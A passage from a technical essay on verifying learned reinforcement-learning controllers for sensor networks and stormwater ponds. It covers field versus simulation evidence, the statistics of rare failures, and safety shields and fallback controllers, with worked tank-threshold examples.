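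Their other example, ten chemical tanks that feed one another, is closer to a drainage network. Each controller opens or closes its tank's inlets. Some tanks can avoid running empty only if the tanks that supply them don't run empty, so the promises follow the direction of flow. Computing the shields took less than a second. A chain of stormwater ponds might allow a similar argument, although someone would have to find suitable promises by hand, as Brorholt and colleagues did.

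Shielding improved performance in only one of the two examples. The shielded tank controllers had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best controllers trained without shields. With the cars, the best unshielded policy had a lower cost than the shielded one, 16,854 compared with 26,435, but it achieved this by driving so close that it risked a crash.

Adalat and colleagues tested their circular promises on six simulated tasks. In one, two agents have to stand on plates that hold doors open while a third goes through. If each agent's shield must allow for anything the others might do, the third agent can never enter, because someone might step off a plate. If the two agents promise to stay on the plates, the third can go through. Nodes that must stay awake to relay a neighbour's data are in much the same position as the agents on the plates.

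Applying this to a sensor network would raise two difficulties. Each node must be able to work out its permitted actions from its own observations, which may be hard if those actions depend on a distant battery. Adalat and colleagues' guarantee also allows the set of promises to change only when a task restarts, but a sensor network runs continuously. Changing the promises at midnight, for example, would require a proof that every state the network could be in then is safe under the new ones.

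Learned control already works in simulation with far larger teams than these proofs cover. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) trained just two policies, one for each type of building, in about 27 minutes and ran them on up to 1,000 agents.

| Work | Task | Number of learned controllers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adalat and colleagues | Robots in a warehouse | 2 | Proven shields |
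| Adalat and colleagues | Plates and doors | 3 | Proven shields |
| Farooq and Iqbal | Drones | 5 to 7 | Estimated collision risk |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Line of cars | 9 | Proven shields |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Chemical tanks | 10 | Proven shields |
| *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* | Buildings | 7 to 1,000 | Performance at scale |

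All of these experiments were simulations, and none involved a sensor network. The line of cars suggests the most promising way to handle more nodes, because one shield served every car and the same calculation would cover a longer line. This approach might also work for a bridge with 112 identical nodes, if each node relied on only a few neighbours and the designer could state what it needs from them. A requirement that involves the whole network, such as a minimum number of active nodes during a typhoon, would be much harder to divide into requirements for each node and its neighbours.

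## How much can simulation and field trials show?

When a network is too large for a proof, engineers have to run the controller and record what happens. They need tests even where a proof exists, because only measurements can confirm its assumptions about sunlight, radio links and batteries. A safety proof also doesn't show that a learned controller works better than a simpler one.

### From the simulator to the field

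The cheapest test uses a simulator, which computes the environment from equations. *pystorms* (Rimer, Mullapudi and colleagues, 2021) explains that stormwater research starts with simulation because trials on real drains raise safety concerns and storms vary too much to compare one trial with the next. Its software connects any controller to a standard model of rain, runoff and pipes, and includes seven scenarios inspired by real drainage systems. A simulator leaves out whatever its designers ignored or simplified. In the Jindo Bridge simulator of Jeong and colleagues, for example, every battery is at the same temperature, and the published equations don't model broken sensors.

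Trace replay uses recorded data instead of equations. It works best when the controller can't affect what was recorded. Birds call whether or not a recorder is on, so Millar and colleagues could take a continuous recording and work out which calls any schedule would have caught. Radio is harder, because a recording made with three repetitions per message doesn't show which packets would have arrived with four. So when Poirot and Landsiedel collected training data for Dimmer, they tried different numbers of repetitions in quick succession under controlled jamming and treated the conditions as identical. This approximation is reasonable when interference changes slowly.

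A hardware testbed has real nodes and radios, usually indoors, and often includes jammers. It captures timing errors and faulty code but not seasons or ageing batteries. Testbeds are also often small. The hardware test by Haque and colleagues, for example, used three LoRa nodes in an indoor setup about five metres across, although LoRa has a range of several kilometres. Each evaluation lasted an hour, in which the three nodes generated about 300 packets.

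A field trial tests the controller under real conditions at the site, but only those that occur during the trial. Engineers can't repeat the same weather with a different controller, and they need separate instruments to find out what the nodes missed.

### Dimmer on an unfamiliar network

Poirot and Landsiedel trained Dimmer's policy on recordings from 18 nodes, mostly with jamming from other sensor radios. They then ran it without retraining on a public testbed with 48 nodes, a layout they didn't know and Wi-Fi interference. Five nodes sent packets at random times to one receiver. The results are averages of ten 10-minute runs:

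| Wi-Fi interference | Dimmer | Non-adaptive protocol | Crystal, a hand-crafted protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 98.3% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 95.8% | 27% | 99% |

The policy coped with a network more than twice as large and with a new kind of interference, which is good evidence that it had not simply memorised its training network. But the policy accounts for only part of the gap between 95.8 and 27 percent, because Dimmer also switched channels and resent unacknowledged packets in this test. The non-adaptive protocol always used three repetitions on a single channel and did not resend lost packets. Under interference, the policy simply raised the repetitions to the maximum of eight. A conventional controller did about as well in those conditions, although it was unstable when the channel was calm. Crystal lost about a quarter as many packets as Dimmer at level 2, but its settings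 came from expert knowledge and preliminary trials on the testbed.

A fairer comparison, on the original 18 nodes, tested Dimmer against a PI controller, a standard design that responds to the current error and the sum of past errors. Poirot and Landsiedel tuned its two constants on the same network. In a run with five minutes of heavy jamming and five of light jamming, separated by calm periods, both controllers delivered 99.3 percent of packets. Dimmer kept the radios on for 12.3 milliseconds per time slot, about 15 percent less than the PI controller's 14.4. In longer tests under constant interference, this saving disappeared once jamming filled about 15 percent of the time, because every repetition was then necessary.

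The part of Dimmer that keeps learning was tested separately for five hours at night. Nodes that learned to stay quiet reduced the average radio time from 11.04 to 9.55 milliseconds, and 99.9 percent of packets arrived. However, the nodes twice tried a combination that broke communication, first after about 30 minutes and again after more than an hour, so a 10-minute test would have ended before either failure.

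### Sixty sensors in a university building

ACES, the system that Fraternali and colleagues built to control solar-powered building sensors, has much better field evidence. They recorded light for 15 days at five kinds of location and used a simulator to train a policy for each. They then ran the policies on the same five nodes for 31 days. No node ran out of energy, and the average time between readings ranged from 35 seconds at a window to 136 seconds near a door.

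Another trial, lasting 15 days, started the controllers without recordings and retrained them every night. Two of five nodes ran out of energy in the first days, and the group was out of action for 4 percent of the trial. Ten further nodes had no outages, but they had 50 percent more energy storage, so the learning method may not be the reason.

The largest trial added 45 motion sensors for two weeks. On average, they caught 86 percent of the events detected by 15 battery-powered sensors that stayed on, ranging from 73 percent in corridors and stairwells to 99 percent at windows. One node in a conference room lost power for about a day after the lights had stayed off for several days. The reported downtime of 0.1 percent matches this one outage across 60 nodes and 14 days. It seems to exclude three nodes with defective hardware that never charged, although a building manager would certainly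 count them as downtime.

The trials revealed several things that the simulator did not include:

- Connecting to the base station took longer than expected, so the fastest setting sent a reading every 17 seconds instead of 15.
- Some nodes leaked more current than others.
- As the network grew from 5 to 60 nodes, disconnections became common and affected about one packet in 20. Each reconnection used extra energy.
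- A change to the building's network addresses cut off the server for four days, and three nodes ran flat.
- One node in a dim corridor never charged properly until the team moved it closer to a light.

A proof about the policy's table would have covered none of these.

### Results from replay and simulation alone

The Terracorder results given earlier (85.3 percent of events caught and an estimated battery life of 1.07 years instead of 0.69) come from replaying two consecutive days of recordings. Those days were in the same season and probably had many of the same birds, so the test shows little about how well the schedule would work three months later.

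Millar and colleagues calculated the battery life from the measured current that each operation draws. They assumed a battery of 13,400 milliampere-hours, a 3-second recording and a Wi-Fi transmission for every event, and a photograph for every third event. The result corresponds to an average current of 1.4 milliamperes instead of 2.2. Their assumptions about recordings and photographs are cautious, but the battery may not deliver its rated capacity, as happened with the nodes in Iceland.

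Jeong and colleagues tested their bridge policy on solar records for the whole of 2018, a year that was not in its training data. They compared it with a policy trained without information about battery wear or a penalty for uneven wear:

| Nodes | Time active, with wear penalty | Time active, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| 56 | 91.1% | 39.7% |
| 112 | 90.1% | 35.4% |

The second column of results is surprising. Without the penalty, the reward increased with the number of active nodes and depended on nothing else, so a policy that kept 90 percent of them active would have scored far higher than the one training produced. Training without the penalty probably went badly, which makes the resulting policy a weak baseline.

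The simulation doesn't include a hand-written rule. An obvious one would keep each node active whenever it has enough charge and otherwise let it sleep. This would waste very little sunlight, so it might match the learned policy's 90 percent, though it might wear the batteries less evenly.

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) compares learned controllers with simple rules in simulated water systems. Over 13 simulated years, a policy trained to release water from a dam met demand and avoided overflows better than four simple rules, such as releasing the recent average demand. In 20 tests of a town's water network, a learned pump controller also outperformed the network's default rules, which switch pumps according to the tank level. Salaorni and colleagues warn that good results in their simulators don't guarantee good results in practice.

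### The statistics of rare failures

Average performance is fairly easy to measure, but showing that a serious failure is rare takes many more trials. Suppose a controller has an unknown probability p of letting a pond overflow in any one storm. If storms are independent, the probability of seeing no overflow in n storms is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

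(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n storms without an overflow, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that a controller fails in fewer than one storm in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 storms without a failure, which would take a century in a town with 30 significant storms a year. If one of the storms causes an overflow, the required number rises to about 4,740, and with two overflows it is about 6,300.

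The 31-day trial of ACES shows how little a trial without failures can establish. Five nodes ran for 155 node-days without an outage. Even if every node-day were independent, the upper bound on the outage rate would be 3/155, or 1.9 percent per day, which would allow about seven outages per node per year. Similarly, the steering controller described earlier completed 1,000 test runs without a crash before a verifier found a possible collision. Those runs left open a crash rate of up to 0.3 percent.

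Simulation can make large numbers of trials practical if the simulator is fast enough. At the speeds Salaorni and colleagues report, 3,000 simulated years of the dam would take just over two minutes, and 3,000 runs of the water network about 61 hours. But the bound then applies only to the simulated system under storms like the simulated ones.

### Many nodes under one storm

Watching 100 ponds through 30 storms is a faster way to collect 3,000 trials only if the ponds fail independently. A cloudburst that overfills one pond is likely to overfill its neighbours, especially if they all use the same policy, so 100 ponds in one storm may provide little more information than one.

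A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of ponds that share each storm, and ρ is the correlation between failures at two of them. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the ponds always fail together. With no overflows in 100 ponds over 30 storms, the results would be:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
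|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | about 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | about 144 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | about 59 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the value of the evidence. Watching more storms, or ponds in regions with different weather, would help more than adding ponds in the same town.

Replayed data has the same problem. The 20,000 simulated months used to train the Jindo policy contain only about 60 separate months of real weather. The simulator could not produce a dark spell longer than any in the records. A random weather generator could, but its designers would have to decide how likely such spells are.

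### Guided search

Most random trials are uneventful, so they reveal little about failures. A guided search spends more of its trials on dangerous conditions:

1. Run the controller through a set of simulated months or storms.
2. Score each run by its margin, such as the lowest battery charge minus the permitted minimum.
3. Keep the runs with the smallest margins and change their conditions slightly, for example by moving two dark days closer together.
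4. Run the new cases and repeat until one violates the requirement or the time runs out.

The search should also penalise implausible weather, or it may report that the controller fails after a month of total darkness.

A simplified battery example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose one day in ten is dark, days are independent, and any four dark days in a row drain the node. In ordinary simulation, only 0.24 percent of 30-day months contain such a run. If the program makes half of all days dark, 64 percent of months contain one, so failures occur about 260 times as often.

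That 64 percent is obviously not the real failure rate. To estimate the real rate, the program has to weight each simulated month by how much more or less likely it would be in real weather, a method called importance sampling. Its efficiency depends heavily on how the program chooses the conditions:

| Simulated weather | Months with a failure | Months needed to estimate the failure rate to within 10% |
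|---|---|---|
| One day in ten dark | 0.24% | about 157,000 |
| Half of all days dark | 64% | more than 100 million |
| Four dark days forced at a random date, the rest ordinary | 100% | about 20 |

Making half of all days dark helps find failures but gives very poor estimates of how often they occur. The most realistic failures, with one dark spell in an otherwise ordinary month, almost never appear in the sample and carry very large weights when they do. Forcing a single dark spell avoids this problem and reduces the work by a factor of more than 7,000. A real search would gain much less, because this example assumes that the engineer already knows exactly what causes the failure.

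Searching for failures in simulation does not prove that a controller is safe, even if the search finds none. Any failures it does find may come from flaws in the simulator rather than the controller. For example, if the simulated battery behaves unrealistically near zero charge, the search will tend to find failures there. Engineers should therefore reproduce important failures on hardware before changing the policy.

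### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates whether a system meets a probability requirement by simulating it repeatedly. A program checks each run against a precise requirement, such as a temporal logic formula, and counts the violations. The exact probabilistic methods described earlier need a list of every possible state, but statistical model checking doesn't, so it could test all 112 nodes on the Jindo Bridge together. A larger network makes each run slower but doesn't increase the number of runs needed for a given precision.

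Deciding when to stop testing as the results come in can save many runs. Suppose an operator will accept a controller if a node's battery runs flat in at most 1 percent of months and reject it if the figure is 3 percent or more, with a 5 percent chance of error in either case. A test of fixed size needs about 520 simulated months. The sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s instead updates a score after every month. The score starts at 0, rises by 1.099 after a month with a failure and falls by 0.0204 after a month without one. The operator accepts the controller when the score reaches −2.94 and rejects it at 2.94.

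If there are no failures, the test accepts the controller after 145 months. On average, it takes about 290 months if the true failure rate is 1 percent and about 200 if it is 3 percent, which is 45 to 60 percent fewer than the fixed test needs. It rejects a very bad controller even sooner. If a node runs flat in one month out of five, the test usually rejects the controller at the third failure, after about 15 months.

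These savings apply to simulated months, which the program can generate independently of one another. In the field, one dark winter affects several consecutive months and every node at the site, so the same calculation would give too much confidence.

### Are learned controllers worth the extra assurance?

A learned controller needs a simulator and training data, and it usually needs more verification than a short hand-written rule. Studies should therefore measure its benefit against the best simple rule available, but many use a weaker comparison. Rimer and colleagues note that researchers often test a stormwater controller on one case study and compare it only with an uncontrolled system.

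Their simplest scenario shows how misleading this can be. Two ponds drain into the same stream during a nine-hour storm, and the controller gets penalty points for flooding or for releasing too much water. Leaving the valves open scores 1,630, and a rule that opens each valve in proportion to its pond's water level scores 1,624. Another hand-written rule, about 20 lines of code, releases water from whichever pond is fuller and holds it back in the other. It scores 0. A learned controller that scored 800 would halve the uncontrolled penalty but still do far worse than this second rule.

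The comparisons for sensor networks are mixed:

| Learned controller | Simpler alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Dimmer, 18 nodes | Tuned PI controller | Same reliability, 15% less radio time |
| Dimmer, 48 nodes, strongest interference | Crystal | 95.8% of packets delivered instead of 99% |
| ACES, simulated week | Hand-written energy rule | 34% less time between readings at four of five locations |
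| Terracorder, replayed day | Waking every 3 seconds | 55% longer estimated battery life, 15% of events missed |
| Jindo Bridge, simulated year | No hand-written rule tested | Unknown |

The energy rule in the ACES comparison sends readings more often when there is light and the stored energy is rising, and less often otherwise. At the fifth location, by a door with little light, the rule and the learned controller were almost equal, with one averaging 328 seconds between readings and the other 337. Haque and colleagues compared their LoRa controller only with another learned design. They left out the ordinary LoRa protocol because it had performed poorly in an earlier study.

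A simpler learned policy can sometimes provide most of the benefit. In simulations by Fraternali and colleagues, a table with 11 rows, one for each energy level, earned an average reward of 670, compared with 833 for the full table of 242 rows. A person could check the 11 rows in a minute, and might well accept 20 percent less reward for that. *Smart Energy Management in Agricultural Wireless Sensor Nodes Using TinyML-Based Adaptive Sampling* (2026) reports a field trial that used a small prediction model instead of reinforcement learning. The model chooses when to measure temperature, and the node stores more readings per transmission as its battery runs down. With both methods, the node used 77.8 percent less energy than with sampling at fixed intervals, and the average temperature error was 0.54 °C. The trial doesn't separate the model's contribution from that of the storage rule, which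 needs no learning.

Hand-written rules have drawbacks too. Poirot and Landsiedel argue that conventional controllers need expert tuning for each site, while Dimmer's policy moved to a new network unchanged. Across a thousand sites, avoiding that tuning could matter more than a small difference in energy use.

Fleet size also matters, because verifying one frozen policy can cover many nodes. Suppose batteries last two years and the radio uses nearly all the energy. Dimmer's 15 percent saving over the PI controller would then avoid about 730 battery changes a year in a fleet of 10,000 nodes, but only one or two in a network of 18. The operator of the large fleet could probably justify the extra verification, but the operator of the small network would do better with the PI controller, which delivered the same share of packets.

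For a stormwater valve, the potential benefit is larger, but so is the harm from a rare failure. A few dozen simulated runs can't show that such failures are rare enough. The hand-written rule needs testing too, although an engineer can work out why it opens a valve. Before paying for thousands of simulated storms and a proof, an operator should run both controllers through the same recorded storms. If the learned controller isn't clearly better on those, it is unlikely to repay the cost.

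## Can a safeguard overrule the controller in time?

Tests can't rule out rare failures, and a proof about the whole policy may not be feasible. An engineer can instead put a safeguard between the policy and the valve or radio it controls, and prove that the safeguard works. That proof concerns one small component, however complicated the policy is. The hard part is making the safeguard step in while a safe outcome is still possible.

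### Shields and fallback controllers

Most of the work behind a shield, which blocks or replaces dangerous actions, happens before installation:

1. Model the part of the environment that matters for the requirement, such as rain and water level, and leave out the rest.
2. Find every state from which the controller can still meet the requirement, whatever the environment does within the model.
3. For each of these states, list the actions that lead only to other states in the set.
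4. Store the lists. During operation, the device looks up the current state and carries out only listed actions.

The states found in step 2 form an invariant, like the range of battery charges in the earlier proof. The policy can choose whatever on the lists earns the most reward.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to apply such lists. A pre-shield gives the policy the list to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces any choice that is not on the list. Either can also work during training, which matters for devices like Terracorder that keep trying random actions on site.

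Their software also handles probabilistic requirements. For each state and action, it computes the risk, which is the probability of violating the requirement if the controller takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits an action if its risk is below a threshold, for example 5 percent over the next 15 steps.

A fallback controller is a simple, trusted controller that takes over completely. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) traces shields back to this older arrangement, the simplex architecture. A shield may change one decision and leave the next to the policy, while a fallback controller might run a valve for the rest of a storm. The fallback controller needs no list of permitted actions, but the designer has to prove how late the switch can happen.

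### A tank with one valve

A small example shows how to find that point. Suppose a tank holds 100 cubic metres. Rain brings in at most 10 cubic metres an hour, each shower lasts at most 12 hours, and at least 6 dry hours follow. An open valve releases 8 cubic metres an hour, and the controller can change the valve once an hour. The flows and times come from a toy example in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2021); the units and tank size are invented.

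In the heaviest rain, the tank gains 2 cubic metres an hour even with the valve open, or 24 cubic metres over the longest shower. If it holds more than 76 cubic metres when such a shower begins, it will overflow whatever the controller does.

But a shield that waited until 76 would be too late. Rain may start just after the controller has decided to keep the valve closed. The tank then gains 10 cubic metres in the first hour and 2 in each of the remaining 11, so the highest level at which closing the valve is safe is:

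100 − 10 × 1 − 2 × 11 = 68

The shield must therefore open the valve whenever the level is above 68 at the time of a decision. At 68 or below, it can allow any action the policy selects. The rule also works for repeated showers, because six dry hours with the valve open lower even a full tank to 52.

For a tank of capacity W, with largest inflow i, outflow o, control period P and longest shower T, the threshold is:

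W − i × P − (i − o) × (T − P)

| Control period | Longest shower | Valve must open above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 hours | 68 m³ |
| 2 hours | 12 hours | 60 m³ |
| 4 hours | 12 hours | 44 m³ |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 44 m³ |
| 1 hour | 46 hours | 0 m³ |

Deciding less often saves energy, but every additional hour between decisions lowers the threshold by 8 cubic metres. The last row shows how a shield can become useless. A designer who allows for a 46-hour downpour gets a valve that must stay open whenever there is any water in the tank, so nothing is ever stored. (That row also needs dry gaps of nearly 12 hours.)

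A single threshold is stricter than necessary. If the device tracks how long it has been raining, it can close the valve at up to 88 cubic metres when at most two hours of the shower remain. A shield that permits every safe action in every state is called maximally permissive. It gives the policy the most freedom, but the device has to track and store more.

### The pond at Vilhelmsborg Skov

Goorden and colleagues applied this idea, only in simulation, to a real stormwater pond south of Aarhus, Denmark. The pond collects rain from nearby neighbourhoods and releases it into a stream through an outlet with a fixed maximum flow. Its two purposes conflict because an emptier pond has more room for the next storm, while a fuller one gives dirt particles, which carry most of the pollution, more time to settle.

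The model covers three days in September 2019 with five showers. The length of each wet and dry spell and the intensity of the rain can differ from the records by about 10 percent. A valve has three settings and, because power is limited, can change only once an hour. Each minute adds a penalty of 1 − w/W, where w is the water level above the permanent minimum and W is its maximum of 300 centimetres, so the penalty falls from 1 at the minimum level to 0 when the pond is full.

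The method has two steps, both carried out by a program called UPPAAL STRATEGO. The first ignores probabilities and looks for the largest set of valve settings that prevents an overflow whatever the timing of the rain, within its limits. The second restores the probabilities and uses Q-learning to find the settings within that set that let the most dirt settle.

In the 2021 results, the fixed outlet let the pond overflow in one of ten simulated runs that started at 100 centimetres. The learned controller kept the water lower, which raised the settling cost by 22 percent, from 2,026 to 2,480. When the pond started at the minimum level, the learned controller lowered the cost by 18 percent. When it started at 150 centimetres, the program found no safe strategy. Goorden and colleagues suggest using that outcome as a flood warning.

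These results lack the safety guarantee they appeared to have. *Optimal control strategies for stormwater detention ponds* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, states that "no safety guarantee can be given". The first step works only for models that the program can turn into a game with whole-number time limits, and it can't do this for the pond because the water level follows differential equations. The 2024 controller instead learns with a penalty of 10,000 for each minute of overflow. Like the 300-point penalty in the building sensors, this penalty discourages failure but does not rule it out.

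The longer version also corrects the valve. In 2021, the widest setting released 1.5 times the permitted 95 litres a second, so the "safe" controller could have broken the discharge permit. Nobody had written the permit down as a requirement. In 2024, the widest setting is 95 litres and the fixed outlet releases two thirds of that. The results, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the chance of an overflow within three days, were:

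| Starting level | Measure | Fixed outlet | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | Chance of overflow | 10–19% | 0–5% |
| 100 cm | Settling cost | 2,015 | 2,157 |
| 0 cm | Chance of overflow | 0–5% | 0–7.7% |
| 0 cm | Settling cost | 2,945 | 2,189 |

The improvement is clear when starting from 100 centimetres. Starting from 0, far more dirt settles, but the intervals overlap so much that the overflow figures are little evidence either way. For 150 centimetres, the 2024 version reports that a controller choosing settings at random overflows at least 95 percent of the time. A good strategy might still do much better, so the starting level may be less dangerous than this figure suggests.

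Goorden and colleagues also tested a controller that relearns its strategy every hour from an updated forecast, looking 12 hours ahead. They ran it on a different pond in SWMM, a detailed stormwater simulator from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Over two and a half weeks, the pond overflowed for 1.2 hours, compared with 24.1 hours for the fixed outlet, and the settling cost fell by 29 percent.

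I would not credit all of that to learning. The fixed outlet could release at most 32 litres a second and the learned controller up to 98, so a simple rule that opened the valve fully as the pond filled might have prevented much of the overflow, but nobody tested one. The forecasts were also unusually good, since the researchers made them by adding uncertainty to the rain that actually fell.

The program simulates only a limited number of runs, so it covers a smaller share of the possible sequences when it looks further ahead. With three settings and hourly decisions, there are 531,441 possible sequences over 12 hours and about 387 million over 18. But looking only 6 hours ahead gave worse results, because the pond was too full when the heavy rain began and overflowed immediately.

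### From ponds to sluices

Nobody appears to have published a field trial of these pond controllers, but later work extends the simulations. Kim, Larsen and colleagues control several connected ponds together in *Compositional Control Synthesis for Water Management System*. *Efficient Multi-level Mine Dewatering Using UPPAAL Stratego* uses the same program to schedule pumps in a mine around changing electricity prices.

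The closest thing to field use is a project on two Danish sluices, at Thorsminde and Hvide Sande, which drain fjords into the North Sea. Interreg North Sea's project page, *DCA*, describes work under way since early 2025. Researchers at Aalborg University are developing a first learned controller, which might operate the gates or only advise the staff. It must keep the water within a safe range, let salt water in only when the wind exceeds 8 metres a second, open the gates for fish at least four times a day, and avoid moving them too often. According to the page, the research includes shielding, and the challenge is computing the shield.

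A second team, at Eindhoven University of Technology, is generating a controller for the same sluices without reinforcement learning. The controller will satisfy every requirement in the model by construction, but the method doesn't optimise for efficiency or prove that a gate eventually opens after a command. Both teams have found that the written operating instructions leave a lot open to interpretation. Turning them into precise requirements has taken considerable time, and must be done before a shield can enforce them.

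### When the model is uncertain

A shield based on a wrong model can permit dangerous actions. A designer may know only roughly how likely a dark day is, or how much water a partly blocked pipe lets through.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for each uncertain probability from data and, as Bacci does, assumes the worst values. Suppose 10 of 100 recorded days were dark, and a long measuring session would drain a node if the next two days were both dark. If days are independent, the best estimate of the risk is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of a dark day runs from about 5 to 18 percent, so the risk could be as high as 3 percent. With a limit of 2 percent, an ordinary shield would allow the session and a robust one would block it. After 1,000 days with 100 dark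 ones, the upper end of the interval falls to 12 percent and the worst-case risk to about 1.4 percent, so the robust shield would also allow the session.

The method also keeps a risk budget for the whole run. If the operator accepts a 2 percent chance of a violation, the shield allows an action only if the worst-case risk that remains afterward, averaged over what might happen next, is within what is left of that budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the shield admits exactly the policies that are safe for all values in the ranges. The guarantee holds for the real environment with the confidence used to estimate the ranges. It also depends on the future resembling the past, so ranges based on ten dry years could be wrong in a wetter decade.

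In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the expert proves a formula safe before installation but leaves some of its quantities open. The device then fills in bounds on them from its own measurements. In one example, a train must stop before a given point. As with the tank, the shield lets the train accelerate only if it could do so for one full control period and still brake in time.

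For the tank, the unknown quantity might be the outflow. If the designer knows only that an open valve releases at least 7 cubic metres an hour, the valve has to open above 57. Once measurements show that it releases at least 7.8, the threshold can rise to 65.8 without a new proof. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Feng and colleagues require that better bounds can only make the shield more permissive. This suits a fixed quantity, but a pipe can clog with leaves and mud, so a bound measured in spring may be false by autumn. In another of their train examples, the slope of the track varies but the model limits how quickly, so the shield loosens its bound as the train moves away from the last measurement. A tank designer could similarly assume a limit on how fast the pipe clogs, and have the device lower its threshold a little each day until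 it measures the outflow again.

### Requirements that change or conflict

Operators sometimes change what they want from a running network. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) presents a shield that accepts new requirements during operation. The shield uses a compact description of a large family of acceptable strategies, so it can often combine an old requirement with a new one without starting again. It can also handle the loss of some actions, for example when a motor fails.

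This shield enforces requirements to eventually complete a task as well as requirements to avoid harm. An adjustable setting determines how strongly it pushes the controller toward the task. At a low setting, a robot mostly pursues its reward and occasionally visits a required place, while a high setting makes it go there urgently. A bridge node might use a low setting for its daily status report and a higher one when a report is nearly due. The evidence so far comes from a simulated robot on a small grid.

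Requirements can also conflict. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The original shield relies on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both requirements, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

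The method checks this assumption while the system runs. When an event violates it, the program pauses normal operation, weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and tests whether the requirements are still achievable. If they aren't, it also weakens a requirement. In the mine, the pump then has to run in high water only if there is no methane. The program computes a new shield from the repaired requirements.

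| Pump controller | Met the repaired requirements after the change | Reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | never | −672 |
| Learned, original shield | never | −747 |
| Learned, shield repaired during operation | always | −765 |
| Fixed rule computed from the repaired requirements | always | −1,018 |

Georgescu and colleagues also tested two learning methods that penalise violations instead of blocking them. Both methods met the requirements throughout training but almost never met them after the change. In a second experiment, a video-game submarine started using oxygen twice as fast as the shield assumed, much like a node with a leaking battery. The repaired shield kept the oxygen requirement but dropped some of the submarine's other goals.

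A stormwater pond could easily face the same conflict as the mine. Its valve has to open when the pond is nearly full and close when the stream below is flooding, and a long storm can cause both at once. A program can find a logically consistent compromise, but it can't determine whether it is worse to flood the street or the fields downstream. The people responsible should settle such priorities before the storm. The repair method also needs a model with a finite number of states, and searching for a repair can be slow.

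### Memory, computation and energy

The tank's shield needs one comparison and one stored number, or a dozen numbers if it tracks the length of the shower. Such a formula fits on any node. A table grows much faster as measurements are added. Suppose a battery shield distinguishes 100 levels of charge, 24 hours of the day, and whether the previous day was dark. With four possible actions, its table needs 19,200 yes-or-no entries, which take up 2.4 kB. Storing a one-byte risk for each entry instead takes 19.2 kB. That is more than the 10 kB of working memory on Dimmer's node, although a fixed table can sit in program storage. Adding another measurement with 100 levels would raise even the yes-or-no version to 240 kB.

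Engineers can reduce this by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety. Pranger and Könighofer also mention a method that activates the shield only in regions where a verifier has found the policy unsafe. The Aalborg researchers store their learned sluice controller as a decision tree, which they can shrink to save memory.

Looking up a permitted action takes almost no energy, and reading the sensor takes little. A node with the power draw of those on the Jindo Bridge would use about 0.003 watt-hours a day to wake for one second an hour and read a water level, which is less than it uses in deep sleep. Keeping its radio on all day to wait for a gateway's veto would use about 4 watt-hours. A shield on the node therefore uses much less of the node's energy than one at the gateway, and it keeps working if the gateway fails.

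Recomputing the whole strategy took Goorden and colleagues about 8.5 seconds on a personal computer for each hourly decision, and they point out that remote ponds may not have such a computer or a mains connection. Assuming the computer draws 50 watts, the calculation uses nearly 3 watt-hours a day, about a thousand times as much as reading the sensor. A gateway could do this calculation and send the result to the node, provided that a simple threshold on the node can overrule it.

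### Wrong readings

A shield acts on the measured state, so a bad sensor can make it fail even if its proof is correct. In *Controlling Stormwater Detention Ponds under Partial Observability*, Kim, Larsen and colleagues added random errors to the water-level sensor in the pond model. The total cost rose from 3,074 with a perfect sensor to 3,575 when the errors had a standard deviation of 15, presumably in centimetres.

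If the designer knows the largest possible error, they can lower the threshold by that amount. A tank sensor that may read up to 5 cubic metres too low needs a threshold of 63 instead of 68. But random errors like those Kim and colleagues used have no largest value. With a standard deviation of 15 centimetres, about one reading in 44 is more than 30 centimetres too low, or one every two days with hourly readings. Averaging nine readings would cut the standard deviation to 5 centimetres if the errors are independent, but it doesn't help when the sensor is covered in mud.

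In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer check whether each new reading is possible according to the model. If the tank held 50 cubic metres an hour ago and the valve has been open since, it must now hold between 42 and 52. A reading of 60 means the sensor is wrong or the inflow exceeds its assumed limit, and in either case the shield's guarantee no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer then let the learning program try any action, reasoning that the proof is no longer relevant, and reward it for returning to conditions the model describes. For a valve above a street, I would much rather hand control to a fallback controller that opens it.

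A frozen sensor can pass this check. If the reading sticks at 40 while the valve is closed, the device can't detect the fault, because a constant reading could also mean that no rain is entering the tank. In heavy rain, the tank would overflow six hours later. A separate float switch, wired directly to the valve, would protect against this without using the sensor or the processor. Since it wouldn't have to wait for the next hourly decision, it could be set as high as the 76-cubic-metre level.

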